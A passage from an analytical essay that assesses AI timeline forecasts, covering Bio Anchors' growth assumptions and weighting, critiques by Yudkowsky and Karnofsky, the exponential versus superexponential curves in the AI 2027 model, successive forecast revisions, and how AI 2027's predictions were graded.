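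A halving every 16 months means efficiency grows 1.7-fold a year. Cotra's adjustment reduced this to about 1.3-fold, while the actual rate was about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for just under a third of the error, and her source's estimate accounts for the rest. Alexander explains that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because researchers have already found most of the improvements for easy tasks, which by then included matching AlexNet.

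Other estimates are close to the new figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for large language models, ranging from about 2.8-fold to fourfold, though one measures training computation and another is based on prices.

### How much the anchors mattered

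Alexander reports that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the Bio Anchors estimates. He isn't sure whether this is the averaging working as intended or just good luck.

Cotra's weights largely explain why the mixture's median is close to that of the medium-horizon hypothesis. The three hypotheses that require less compute have a total weight of 35%, and so do the two that require more and the catch-all combined. If the hypotheses' ranges didn't overlap, the two medians would be identical. Removing the other hypotheses would then leave the median unchanged but make the forecast look far more certain.

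Alexander goes too far in also arguing that the differences between horizons barely matter compared with the twelve powers of ten that AI has to cross. In the simplified table, moving from the lowest requirement to the highest delays the date by twelve years with slow growth and seven with fast growth, while the error in growth moves the central date by ten years.

The anchors also play a larger role in Crox's calculation than in Alexander's account. Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has the correct growth figures, but Crox changed both the growth figures and the computation required. Faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox lowered the computation required from 10³⁶ operations, a figure in line with Bio Anchors, to about 2 × 10³², based on a rough guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of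 the tasks in AI research. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. His average across several scenarios was 2030.

The assumed growth rate was probably the biggest mistake among the inputs that researchers can measure, but Cotra's central estimate of the requirement may also have been too high. Her weights allowed for a lower requirement, since 2 × 10³² is well within the range of the hypotheses with lower requirements, but they couldn't allow for faster growth because all six hypotheses assumed slow growth.

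It is hard to decide between the horizons from events so far, because Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model needs in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Under her short-horizon hypothesis, a model might learn to plan over long periods without much direct experience of long tasks, so an AI that could do a month's work after training mostly on short tasks would support the hypothesis. Alexander considers the hypothesis with a horizon of seconds "ruled out" because AI can already do tasks that take people hours and still isn't transformative, but his argument treats the horizon as a limit on task length.

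### Whether the method was unsound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, objected to Bio Anchors in 2021. He didn't believe the computation in brains or evolution had much to do with what AI would need. He also expected new kinds of AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

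Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report doesn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the report as a way to set limits on the date rather than to find it. Read that way, the report did reasonably well as a case that transformative AI would probably come this century, but it was a poor guide to how soon it might come, since it gave only about an 8% chance by 2030.

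Alexander replies to Yudkowsky that no such change of method has occurred. Progress has remained fairly smooth and measurable, and most of it has come from more computation, as Cotra expected. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before the 2050s, because Yudkowsky's argument allowed for either a new method or quick success with the old one.

Yudkowsky's defenders have answered that this is too lenient on the method. They point out that in 2024 companies began to get much better results by letting models reason for longer before answering, a gain that training computation doesn't capture. Alexander considers the change relevant but too small to explain the model's error. The AI Futures Project gave the defenders some support in August 2026, when it wrote that treating training computation as the single number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught".

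The defenders also object to the averaging itself. An economist's forecast for next year's growth might include a 10% chance of economic collapse after the Second Coming and a 10% chance of enormous growth after aliens arrive. The two extremes might cancel out and leave a sensible median, but a prime minister would still have reason to doubt the economist's other numbers. The defenders put the evolution hypothesis in the same category as these two scenarios, because most of the computation it counts took place in the nervous systems of tiny worms.

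The comparison is unfair to Cotra, who gave reasons for treating evolution's computation as a soft upper limit. But it is a good argument against being reassured by a stable median. If one bad method produced all the hypotheses, getting the same answer after removing most of them shows only that they were evenly balanced. Better evidence for Bio Anchors is that its general picture, in which AI improves steadily as companies spend more on computation, has been useful for six years.

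### The growth curves behind AI 2027

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* also used a weighted mixture, this time of growth curves. It extrapolated METR's time horizon to the level the team thought a fully automated coder would need. In the AXRP interview, Eli Lifland said they gave 45% to exponential growth (each doubling takes the same time), 45% to superexponential growth (each doubling is faster than the last), and 10% to slower growth.

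The choice between the first two makes a very large difference. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and, in the superexponential case, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time elapsed | Exponential growth in horizon | Superexponential growth in horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5-fold | 6-fold |
| 24 months | 28-fold | 74-fold |
| 36 months | 147-fold | About 4,300-fold |
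| 50 months | 1,024-fold | Infinite |

In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 5/0.1 = 50 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second.

The blogger titotal argued that the team had little evidence for such a curve. Lifland defended the model as the least bad one available, and said he published it so that readers could see the team's reasoning and critics could improve on it. He also thinks the horizon must eventually become infinite. If AI becomes better than the best people at tasks of every length, there is no length at which it fails half the time. He adds that an AI able to do a task that takes a person 100 years would need few new skills to do one that takes 500.

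This is a reasonable argument that growth will be superexponential at some point, but it doesn't determine when or how strongly. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that he hadn't known of much empirical support for the superexponential curve, and that he had split the weight evenly partly because other people disagreed with him. Despite the criticism, he gives superexponential growth about 90% in the group's newer model, with a wide range of possible strengths.

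He set the strength mostly by intuition. He judged how much harder some increases in task length were than others, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model, then chose the value that best fitted those judgements. He also gave a little weight to how well the curve matched past data.

METR's Thomas Kwa singled out this input in February 2026, when he calculated that it could move the newer model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Part of the reason is how the formula adds up doublings. Reaching a horizon 2,000 times as long takes about 11 doublings. If each takes as much effective computation as the last, the total is 11 times what the first one needs. If each takes 10% less than the last, the total is 6.9 times, and if each takes 20% less, 4.6 times. In the model, growth in computation and research staff also slows within a few years, so if the milestone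 isn't reached during the period of fast growth, its forecast date can slip by a decade or more.

Kwa built a model with 8 inputs instead of 33 and left out the time horizon. Its median date for AI to automate 99% of AI research is 2032, even though it assumes that capability doesn't grow superexponentially and that AI never automates everything. Dates in the early 2030s therefore don't depend on the disputed superexponential curve, although the earliest dates the team got with this method depended on it.

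### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project released its newer model on 31 December 2025, and has since updated its forecasts several times. These are the authors' median dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median was 2030, for a slightly more demanding milestone. He later moved it to about 2032 and then back again.

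The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April revision mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had revised its tests and evaluated new models, and the time horizon was growing faster than the forecasters had thought. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time of four months, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

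The authors are right to revise often, and they explain their reasons unusually clearly. But a median that can move by two years within months is sensitive to each new piece of evidence, so any one version is provisional. The November 2026 estimate of AI's own contribution to progress moved the dates earlier again.

### Grading the story

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events in 2025 moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions seemed to be on schedule.

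Some of AI 2027's predictions were inaccurate. It predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but the gap between the top American companies was at most about two months. Its revenue prediction of $18 billion was closer to OpenAI's actual annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion.

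The 65% depends on how the team averaged the results. It grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computation, where progress was mostly on schedule. Partition dependence therefore affects the scoring too. The team sensibly preferred categories because it considers computation less informative about timing than direct measures of ability, but someone with other priorities could defend 80%.

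Errors in the original forecast also affected the grade. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in an erroneous graph the team had shared. The team had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up researchers at the start of the forecast. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what it had thought the speedup was at the start of the year, so the grade was arguably too harsh.

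*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, 21 months before its rapid takeoff begins in January 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would start in December 2027 and end in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computation and staff, the team put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026, the team raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace and said that at 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the increase may come from the team no longer grading older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had done badly. The team also reported new misses. As far as it knew, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. A survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had shown no progress, which the team called its biggest error.

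### What the grades can test

The grades are good evidence that *AI 2027* described the near future better than most people would have expected in April 2025. They also help correct the story's pace. But they provide little evidence about whether 45% was the right weight for superexponential growth, because the growth curves are so similar at first.

Suppose measurement error and other surprises give the time horizon a standard deviation of one doubling, and the measured horizon falls exactly on the superexponential curve in the table. After one year, that result would be 1.02 times as likely under superexponential growth as under exponential growth. After two years it would be 2.7 times as likely, and after three about 150,000 times. A forecaster who started with equal weights on the two would put about 50% on superexponential growth after one year and 73% after two.

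Even that calculation overstates what the test can show. If AI speeds up AI research, the time horizon may double faster and faster in calendar time even if each doubling takes as much effective computation as the last. Someone who sees an accelerating trend would have to work out how much of the acceleration came from better research tools before attributing it to the superexponential curve. In METR's note, Kwa says he would like to test his model on data from before 2026 but doubts that he can, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

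If the superexponential curve turns out to be right, the Brier penalty would be 0.30 for Lifland's original 45% and 0.01 for his later 90%, but one outcome isn't enough to test his calibration.

Testing the team's weights properly would take many such forecasts, with the probabilities recorded in advance. An AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed with the AI Futures Project, is a start, because many people forecast the same measures of AI progress for 2025. They predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue. Repeating the survey each year would build a record of short-range forecasts. To learn about the growth curves, the organisers would also have to ask what each curve predicts for the following year, so that the results could raise or lower its weight.
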